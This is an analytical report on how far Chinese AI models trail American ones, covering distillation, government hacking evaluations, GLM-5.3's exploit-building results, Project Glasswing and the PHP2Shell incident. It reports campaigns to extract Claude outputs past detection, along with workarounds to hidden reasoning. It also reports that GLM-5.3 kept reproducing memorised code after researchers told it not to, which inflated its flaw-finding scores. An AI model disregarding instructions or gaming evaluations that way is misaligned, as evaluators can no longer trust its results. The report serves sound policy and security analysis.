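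The gap seemed to narrow in 2026. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, have trailed closed models by an average of four months since January. In July, NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reported an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. In September, Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, put the gap between open and closed models at 4.4 months, using data from METR, a non-profit that measures how long the tasks models can complete would take human experts. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Mozilla campaigns for open models, though its result is close to Epoch AI's.

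A model's measured lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), estimates the lag of Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives heavy weight to agents and short coding tasks, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary calculation of Epoch AI's index. Moonshot had published results on 35 tests, but none covered hacking and few involved much mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of hard, mostly unpublished problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. Laboratories can train for well-known tests, so unpublished ones are usually a better guide to general ability.

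By November the gap seemed to have widened again. Epoch AI put Zhipu's GLM 5.3 six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, according to Tom's Hardware. On the Artificial Analysis index, the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly disadvantaged Chinese models, but the American laboratories had also released much better models.

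These measurements generally count from a model's public release, which probably makes the lead look shorter than it is. American companies often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. Anthropic's staff, for example, had a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. ChinaTalk adds about two months for this, which would make the true lead about nine months.

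Most published gaps are also backward-looking, measuring how long ago American models reached the ability that Chinese models have now. A defender preparing for a Chinese Mythos needs to know how long China will take to match the best American model. In July scaling01 extended the trends on Epoch AI's index and estimated that a Chinese model would reach Mythos Preview's general ability in March 2027, about 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. Moonshot's and Zhipu's steeper trends gave late December 2026, or about nine months. The dates could differ for hacking, where Chinese models may be further behind or closer than they are in general ability.

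### Why the lead is shorter than the ratio predicts

Distillation is the most important explanation for why Chinese models are closer to US models than you would expect from their compute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) points out that the technique also has ordinary uses. OpenAI offers customers tools for distilling its models, and Black Forest Labs used distillation to make smaller versions of its own image generator.

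A laboratory that distils another's model saves compute because the other laboratory has already done the compute-heavy part of training. American companies now use more than half their compute for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A rival that trains on the successful solutions doesn't have to run most of the failed attempts.

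In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that the American companies considered this a breach of their terms of service. In September Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months. Alibaba alone accounted for 151 million of these, and ChinaTalk says its campaign concentrated on software engineering and long tasks. Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw distillation on this scale, so it has an interest in making the problem look serious.

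Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, far more than the roughly 4 billion that were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1, a model that works through problems in steps, into smaller models. But it is hard to say how much Chinese models improved as a result. Anson Ho of Epoch AI compared the distilled versions of R1 with models trained in the usual way. Distillation seemed to reduce the initial training compute needed several-fold on one science test, but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Ho distrusts such results because they vary so much. The American model Olmo 3 offers a broader comparison. It outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, though improvements other than distillation also contributed. Ho tentatively concludes that distillation reduces the compute a laboratory needs several-fold,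 but probably not tenfold.

The Institute for Progress's assumption of four times is within that range. If it is right, a ratio of 16 leaves a lead of 6.5 months when G is 13, close to the average of seven that Epoch AI measured. A G of 5 would leave about ten months, and a G of about 6 would fit the nine-month estimate that allows for unreleased models. The formula can therefore explain the observed lead with several combinations of G and distillation, and the measurements aren't precise enough to show which is right. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft makes a similar estimate, telling Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation.

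Others think distillation matters less. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is fairly harmless data processing and that DeepSeek's use of Claude was quite small. He was responding to the February disclosure, however, and the September figure was 11 times as large. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* adds that distillation has limited power to improve a model, and that American researchers recognise many Chinese innovations as genuine.

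Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that their progress came from distillation. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5 but published no proof. Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too short to train such a model. In *Being second best in the AGI race just got way cheaper*, ignacyr still finds it plausible that K3 trained on Claude's data. Moonshot's reply is a good argument that Fable 5 didn't supply most of K3's training data, but it doesn't rule out data from earlier Claude models, or a small amount of Fable 5 data added near the end of training.

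Some evidence also comes from outside the American laboratories. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, in The Straits Times, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and government documents, which found that companies now routinely distil American models. Most of the resulting models are small and specialised, so the review is better evidence of how common distillation is than of how much the leading laboratories gain from it. Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation was a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft.

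Distillation can't fully replace chips, because a small model can't match everything a large one can do. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) scored 72.6%, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. IFP concludes that chip controls also limit how much Chinese laboratories can gain from distillation, since a laboratory with few chips can't train or run a large distilled model.

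### If distillation becomes harder

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic has said its measures reduced the data distillers harvested by 90–99% and might cost it 5–7% of its revenue. OpenAI tested its defences by hiring people to extract hidden reasoning. Their success rate fell from 54% to under 1%, according to ChinaTalk.

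If these defences held, the lead could in theory grow by the six or seven months attributed to distillation. Tom's Hardware gives an estimated gap of nine months if distillation becomes harder. The change would take time because Chinese laboratories can keep using the data they already have.

The defences probably won't hold completely, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign servers, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Martindale (2026) considers the purchase of these conversations harder to stop than direct collection in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary.

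Hiding the reasoning works least well for coding, which is also the skill an AI hacker needs most. When an agent edits a file or runs a test on a customer's computer, the customer can see each action, and a laboratory can check whether the finished code works. MiniMax's campaign, which accounted for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic disclosed in February, focused on agents that write code.

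Chinese laboratories benefit from American work in other ways. They can buy the exercises that American companies use for reinforcement learning, which suppliers often sell much more cheaply a few months later. They can also read published research, hire people who know what worked elsewhere, or steal secrets. ChinaTalk calls all of this "drafting", after the way a cyclist saves energy by riding behind another. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) similarly distinguishes abilities that China developed itself from those derived from the United States. Part of the lead would therefore change if American laboratories slowed down and gave their rivals less to copy.

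### Could algorithms matter more than chips?

If Huang is right that better algorithms improve performance far more than better chips do, and that this favours China because it has many AI researchers, the compute ratio is a poor guide to who will develop a capability first.

He is right that better methods quickly reduce the need for chips. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, estimates how much less compute it takes each year to match an existing model's ability. A weighted average of the trends gives a sixtyfold fall, and the median gives a sixteenfold one. The author expects a fall of about twentyfold in the next year. At that rate, a Chinese laboratory with a sixteenth of the American compute could match a given model after about 11 months without adding any chips. If it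 also doubled its compute every year, it would need about nine months.

Those nine months already include much of the benefit of distillation, because the estimate compares released models, some of which were trained on other models' outputs. Subtracting another six months for distillation would count much of that benefit twice. The estimate is also very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that different assumptions can change some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten, and that much of the improvement may come from better training data instead of new algorithms.

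Huang's comparison also leaves out the number of chips. If each chip improves by 25%, the yearly rate he gave Patel, and a laboratory buys four times as many chips, its compute grows fivefold. American laboratories can buy that many far more easily than Chinese laboratories can.

A method that both countries use raises G and so shortens the lead in months. But to overtake the Americans, Chinese laboratories would have to keep finding better methods that their rivals couldn't copy. Ho sees little reason to expect that. DeepSeek's inventions have saved a great deal of compute, and a shortage of chips may push researchers to take risks that richer laboratories avoid. But testing ideas takes compute, and most of what AI laboratories spend on compute goes to experiments. Some methods also work better at a larger scale, which benefits whoever has more chips. OpenAI and Google developed many of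 the most important ones, including the first models trained to reason through problems at length.

DeepSeek's R1 is the best example for Huang's side. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained it with about a tenth of the compute used for OpenAI's o1, the first of these reasoning models, although the figure for o1 is little more than a guess. R1 appeared a few months after o1, so it is good evidence that a Chinese laboratory can catch up with less compute once something is known to be possible, but it doesn't show that the same laboratory could have got there first.

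Even a laboratory that could copy every new method immediately would need time to use it. In Ho's example, a new training run takes three months, during which the leaders continue to improve. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't spared them most of the compute that research requires.

Some Chinese executives have similar doubts. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned the company's AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. The Information reported that he wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost gave another reason, that Zhang thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap with the Americans but would make it difficult to surpass them.

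The record since 2023 suggests that Huang is right that algorithms are important but draws the wrong conclusion from this. Chinese laboratories have stayed much closer to American ones than a compute ratio of 16 would imply, partly because of better methods, but none has produced the leading model on Epoch AI's index.

### What a month is worth when progress speeds up

A month of lead represents a larger difference in ability when models are improving faster. METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026) that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks most of the speedup came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so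 outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

Earlier public data did not show the change clearly. IFP notes that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, while Epoch AI's index showed no recent acceleration as of August. METR's assessment is newer and is based on information that Epoch AI didn't have, but it covers one company.

If both countries' models improved twice as fast, ln G would double and the lead in months would halve. A ratio of 16 would then give 6.5 months instead of 13. Chinese models would be just as far behind in ability, because each month would bring twice as much progress. The shorter lead could still be worse for defenders, since a hospital that needs three months to replace an old system may not be able to do it in six weeks.

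The outcome is different if only the Americans speed up. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind and keep improving at the old rate, while American models start improving twice as fast. After six months, Chinese laboratories would need 13 months at their own rate to match the best American model. But a measurement of how long ago American models reached the current Chinese level would still show a gap of seven months, because they reached it before the acceleration. Published gaps could therefore miss a growing lead for some time.

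An outcome between these cases seems most likely. American laboratories can run more copies of the best models to help with research, and Ho expects this to widen the gap in ability even if the compute ratio stays the same. But Chinese researchers can use many of the same American models through public services, and the methods that AI discovers may spread like any others.

OpenAI's pretraining results suggest that progress could become faster still. Pretraining is the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, and its loss measures how bad the predictions are. In November, OpenAI published a record of its models' loss on the company's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest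 a slowdown.

A lower loss doesn't translate directly into the ability to do a task, so OpenAI's models aren't necessarily becoming useful seven times faster. But an improvement in pretraining could still make Chinese laboratories' position harder, because distillation mostly transfers skills that models acquire later in training. A rival would find the improvement more difficult to copy from a model's answers. It would have to discover the method or obtain it in some other way, and then find enough chips to train a new model with it.

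## How far behind are Chinese models at hacking?

Most published estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models average over mathematics, coding, science questions and other skills. Patel's argument depends only on hacking, and a lab can be much closer to its rivals in one skill than in the rest. Separate hacking tests by government institutes in Britain and the United States now provide some direct evidence on how long the lead lasts.

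### What changed in April 2026

To take over a well-protected program, an attacker usually has to find a flaw, use it to gain some small forbidden power, such as reading memory that should be off limits, and then combine several such powers to control the machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, by Anthropic researchers Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), explains that Mythos Preview could find complex flaws, but the company was more worried by its ability to carry out the later steps and put together a complete attack.

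In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that the model continued the steady improvement on short challenges and did significantly better than earlier models at simulated multi-step attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest challenges on average, against 68.6% for Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today.

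Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence in June. It found that Mythos Preview was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that its practical gain in finding them was unclear. A Chinese model that matches Mythos Preview only at finding flaws therefore hasn't matched that advance.

### How the tests work

The simplest tests are sets of separate challenges. AISI uses 70 such challenges to compare models over time. Eighteen need a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest are for people with more than ten years in security. Each model gets five attempts at each challenge and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

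ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The early stages include crashing the program, and the last is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Models get credit for partial progress, so a model can score respectably without completing a single attack.

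Researchers use simulated networks to test whether a model can carry out a long operation by itself. In AISI's "The Last Ones", the model starts with access to a company's network and has to complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but human time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to work out how one program worked, a task that could take an expert about 12 hours.

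The results also depend on how much compute each attempt may use. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. At advertised prices, that would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model for the price of one with Opus, so comparing the models at equal token counts may understate what the cheaper one can do on a given budget.

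The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing office, combines results from several tests into one score. A model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the lower-scoring model solves a task half the time, the higher-scoring one should solve it about 91% of the time.

### Four to seven months

AISI's July estimate that Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind comes entirely from hacking tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* warns readers not to draw conclusions about other abilities, though NDTV's headline was about Chinese AI in general.

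AISI matched each Chinese model with the American model that performed most like it and counted the months between their releases. On the 70 challenges, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In The Last Ones, it kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with the older Opus 4.5. AISI trusts this second result less because it has fewer simulated networks than challenges and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

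CAISI (2026) also tested GLM-5.2 and agreed with the shorter gap, finding the model about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6. Overall, it considered the model similar to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, two months before Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which CAISI put about eight months behind overall in May 2026, also seems to have been less far behind in hacking, at least on the short challenges.

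| Chinese model | General ability | Hacking challenges | Simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 8 months behind | 5 months | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months behind | 4 months | Just under 7 months |

The general figures come from CAISI and the hacking figures from AISI, so the choice of tests may explain some of the difference. But neither model seems to have been much worse at hacking than at other things, which is disappointing if the aim is to keep dangerous abilities out of reach.

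CAISI's earlier evaluations of Chinese models were less favorable. In September 2025 CAISI reported "shortcomings and risks" in DeepSeek's models. Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in hacking and mathematics.

### Why Kimi K3 looked so far behind

In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 "significantly below" the most recent American models with strong hacking abilities. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what those models could do.

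| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: flaws that led to arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones: average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

(The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's report on the assessment.)

Even so, K3 was probably only three to five months behind. GLM-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.6, from February, and K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on both tests, so K3 was probably somewhere between the American models of February and those of April. It looked much further behind because the American models had made an unusually large jump in April.

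K3 also completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone gave it access. GPT-5.5 succeeded in two of ten attempts in April, a difference that means little with so few attempts. By July the best American models were succeeding six or seven times in ten.

The Decoder suggests distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. This is plausible because a laboratory can copy only what American models output, and their public versions have safeguards that restrict help with hacking. If so, Chinese laboratories would have to develop more of this skill themselves, and the American lead might be longer in hacking than in coding. Judging by Zhipu's next model, they could probably develop it quickly.

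### Has a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview?

The first claims that a Chinese model had matched Anthropic's restricted model, Mythos Preview, came in June and concerned only finding flaws. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, cites tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by the Wall Street Journal that put GLM-5.2 in roughly the same range as Mythos Preview at this task. Epoch AI had doubts about how much Mythos Preview had improved at finding flaws, so matching it there was much easier than matching its ability to exploit them.

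Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the model's files for two weeks. Anthropic published its own tests of the model in September. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write that models with abilities like Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. That difference is small enough to be chance.

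GLM-5.3 also took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 tasks from a second, internal Anthropic test, where GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 had scored zero. *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero. In August, then, one Chinese laboratory had this ability, but it hadn't spread to all the leading ones.

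Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants tighter controls, so it benefits if people see Chinese models as dangerous. But it also sells its own models as the best, so it has little reason to exaggerate how close a cheaper rival has come. CAISI's separate assessment supports the finding. It put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Four months before August is April, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

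GLM-5.3 did less well in other tests. It completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in an assessment by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models. GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment. GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular's researchers had told it not to. Memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). A model that remembers a program's corrected version can spot the flaw by comparison, but this doesn't help it find flaws that nobody has fixed.

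Memory is less likely to explain some of Anthropic's other results. Working with human researchers, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. It combined them into an exploit that could read any file on a computer whose user visited a malicious page. In another trial, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two flaws that were already public. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of a person's attention and eight hours of the model's work, and cost $20.40.

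GLM-5.3 seems to have roughly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, but the evidence that it did so at attacking whole networks is much weaker. Mythos Preview had also improved in the meantime. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts in May. The newer version also succeeded in three of ten attempts at "Cooling Tower", a simulated attack on industrial control systems that no model had finished before.

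By August, a model could match the April one and still trail the best American models. By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 was level with Anthropic's newer Mythos 5 at finding flaws, scoring 84.5% against 83.8% on the CyberGym test. But it was worse at exploiting them, scoring 54.4% on ExploitBench against 78.0% for Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On another exploit test, with a six-hour limit, Mythos 5 completed 247 tasks and GLM-5.3 completed 130.

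### How the result compares with the predictions

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the lead in building exploits lasted just over four months, or nearly five if measured until outsiders could download GLM-5.3. Measured from when Anthropic's staff first had the model, the lead was about six months. But Zhipu's staff must also have had GLM-5.3 for some time before August, so the true lead was probably shorter than six months.

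McGuire, Sacks and Amodei gave longer figures in April and May, of about six to 12 months. If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, the earlier rate of progress would have produced a model like it in about November, three months after GLM-5.3 arrived.

The observed lead of four or five months is consistent with the formula for converting a compute ratio into months, but only under some assumptions. With effective compute growing thirteenfold a year, a ratio of 16 to one gives a lead of about 6.5 months after allowing for distillation. If both countries' models now improve twice as fast, the formula gives just over three months, and the two months that the controls may have added to the lead shrink to about one. The observed lead falls between these two estimates.

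A single match can't establish which assumptions are right, and GLM-5.3 may be unusual. It shares a base model with GLM-5.2 but scores more than twice as high on exploitation tests. Zhipu's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes all of the gains to post-training, the stage after pretraining. Zhipu calls the hacking ability "emergent" and writes that it developed faster than expected. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, so the ability can't have been a complete surprise.

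Zhipu caught up with Mythos Preview's exploits without a new, larger base model, which weakens the claim that a shortage of training compute will hold back Chinese hacking. Post-training can also use a great deal of compute, so chips may still have limited how soon Zhipu finished. But a laboratory with few chips can use them for hacking and accept slower progress elsewhere, and then its gap in general ability is a poor guide to how dangerous its models are.

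### What public tests can't show

The institutes can test only the models they can access. A Chinese laboratory might have a better model that it hasn't released, or might give one to the government first. Chinese companies have usually released their models quickly, but Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's files for safety testing and gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments. If Chinese laboratories start holding back their best hacking models, as American ones do, public comparisons will make the American lead look longer than it is, while unreleased American models make it look shorter.

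Chinese state programmes are harder still to assess. A secret programme would need chips, so it probably couldn't train a far larger model than Zhipu's without using a noticeable share of the country's supply. But it could start from GLM-5.2, whose files have been public since June. Zhipu's experience suggests that a skilled team could greatly improve that model's hacking with further training, and nobody outside the programme would see the results. AISI thinks it probably underestimated the Chinese models it tested slightly, because it made no special effort to get the most out of them, as a military or intelligence agency would.

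The simulated networks probably exaggerate what models from any country can do in practice. The Last Ones has no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. Its designers also made sure there was a way through. A real bank might notice the intruder at step three, so a model that averages 28.5 steps in the simulation isn't necessarily much more dangerous to that bank than one that averages 17.

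## What can defenders do with a few months' head start?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which roughly matched it at building exploits, 129 days later, on 14 August. That gap was a first test of Patel's claim that a head start lets Americans secure their software before Chinese models can attack it.

### From a flaw to an installed fix

Someone has to find the flaw and check that it is real, because models make mistakes. The people who maintain the program then have to write and release a fix, and the owner of each computer has to install it. A lead protects a computer fully only if all of this is finished before the rival has a comparable model.

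AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws much more than the work that follows. Anthropic wrote in May that software security used to be limited by how fast people could find flaws, and is now limited by how fast they can check, report and fix them.

Under the industry's usual timetable, which was not designed for a race between models, researchers keep a flaw secret for 90 days after finding it. If it is fixed sooner, they wait until about 45 days after the fix, so that users have time to install it. If the maintainers need nearly all of the 90 days, the process takes about 135 days, which is longer than the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3. With a lead of 6.5 months, or 198 days, defenders would have to find such a flaw in the first nine weeks for the process to finish before the lead ends.

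Many fixes are faster. Anthropic says maintainers took two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw that Mythos Preview had found, and at that speed the process takes about two months. But they had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then, so the average probably leaves out most of the slow fixes.

### Project Glasswing

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving Mythos Preview to defenders, started with about 50 organisations. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more in over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations. The new organisations had at most 73 days with the model before GLM-5.3 appeared. Many of the 200 make software that others depend on, so their fixes protect far more than 200 organisations. But Anthropic wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers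 and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

The first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software within about a month. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's May update gave no total for how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed.

The browser Firefox is the best-documented success. Its maker, Mozilla, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026). Mythos Preview found 271 of the 423. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* rates 180 of those 271 as highly severe, meaning that ordinary use of the browser, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them. An attacker can rarely take over a computer through Firefox with a single flaw, because there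 are several layers of protection to get past.

Mozilla could move this fast because it had already built a system in which models write and run tests to prove that a suspected flaw is real, and had connected it to its normal process for tracking and releasing fixes. More than 100 people contributed code, and few open-source projects have that many people available.

The work went much more slowly in other open-source software. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects, and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, found only 97 confirmed fixes. On 2 November, Anthropic (2026) put the totals at 5,087 flaws reported and 629 fixed. By then its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, most of them still unchecked.

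Anthropic made roughly half of those reports after the end of August, which left many maintainers little time to respond. But even if all 629 fixes were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those flaws in more than five months. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known fix rose from about 1,500 to about 4,500.

These flaws may be less dangerous than they sound. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026), who works for a security company, found that among flaws rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers only 51.3%. He also noticed that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the detailed ledger listed 202. Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, had already complained that almost nothing was fixed and that Anthropic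 expected people to take its word for the rest. The counts also miss some fixes, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it.

Defenders are mainly short of people. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they had no spare capacity, and some asked it to send reports more slowly. Companies that can change their own code don't have to wait for volunteers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used a weaker, publicly available Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws.

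### The PHP emergency

In October 2026 the whole process went wrong in public with PHP, a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. @IT's *PHP脆弱性問題は“また起こる”* recounts that in 2024 a developer working on PHP noticed signs of a problem in how it handles running out of memory. The work stalled because nobody knew how to attack the problem and each possible fix risked breaking other software. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security snafu* reports that the foundation behind PHP has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time.

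On 11 August 2026, a researcher at the security company Calif reported a way to take over a server through the old PHP problem. OpenAI independently identified the same cause that day. Researchers used AI models in the investigation, but a consultant pointed out in ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* that a person had decided where to look. PHP's maintainers made the fix their top priority and planned to release it on 22 October.

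On 20 October, the identification numbers of two flaws, soon nicknamed PHP2Shell, leaked online. The maintainers brought the release of the fix forward by a day. Fastly's *PHP2Shell* reports that Calif then accidentally published a video of its exploit working. The next morning Chainguard, a company that had received the fix early, published it more than six hours before everyone else could get it. By the official release, scans for vulnerable servers, run with tools named after the flaws, were already coming from more than 100 internet addresses.

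The official release helped attackers too, because anyone who compares the old code with the new can see what the maintainers changed. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*, Cloudflare's chief executive said his company saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours. Some traffic of this kind was defensive. About a third of the requests that Fastly recorded from tools named after the flaws were labelled by their senders as defensive checks.

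The attempts led to few known break-ins. SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no mass exploitation five days after the release, and ITPro knew of only a handful of confirmed cases after about three weeks. In the most serious case, an attacker whom the security company Palo Alto Networks describes as Chinese-speaking entered a US government-affiliated network through its firewall equipment and decrypted a stored password, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part*. Installing the fix afterwards doesn't make a stolen password safe.

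Once a fix is published, attackers can study it and try to exploit the flaw before owners install the fix. They can do this with a model that couldn't have found the flaw itself, because the fix shows where it is. GLM-5.3's smaller version had already built an exploit from two public flaws for about $20. A capability lead therefore helps defenders more with finding and fixing flaws than with getting the fixes installed.

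A head start still gives defenders some protection at the last step, when owners install the fix. Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that researchers at Wiz, another security company that worked on the flaws, said exploiting them took a chain of steps at the edge of what human experts could manage. That difficulty is probably one reason there were so few break-ins. If many attackers had models that could easily build such exploits, owners would have less time to install the fix.

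### A lead of 6.5 months

The formula for converting a compute ratio into months gives a lead of about 6.5 months for a ratio of 16 to one, after allowing for distillation. Counted from 7 April, that lead would have ended on 22 October. If defenders had found one serious flaw in each of several systems on the first day, how long it took to fix each flaw and install the fix would have determined which systems were safe by the end.

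| System | From report to fix | Installation | Safe after 198 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | About 2 weeks | Automatic for most users, perhaps months for the slowest | Mostly |
| PHP on servers that a hosting company manages | 71 days | 96% within 2 days | Almost all |
| PHP on cloud servers that owners manage | 71 days | 13% after 2 days, 23% after 2 weeks | Some |
| PHP versions 5.4 to 8.1, no longer supported | 71 days, but no finished release | 2.8% moved to a fixed version in 2 weeks | Very few |
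| Refrigeration controllers | Unknown | Most owners who acted disconnected them | Only if disconnected |

The two-week figure for Firefox is Anthropic's average for open-source software, and Mozilla's pace in April suggests it can work at least that fast. Firefox normally updates itself, but Mozilla usually keeps the details of a fixed flaw private for several months to protect people who are slow to update. Even if the slowest users took three months to update, most of the lead would remain.

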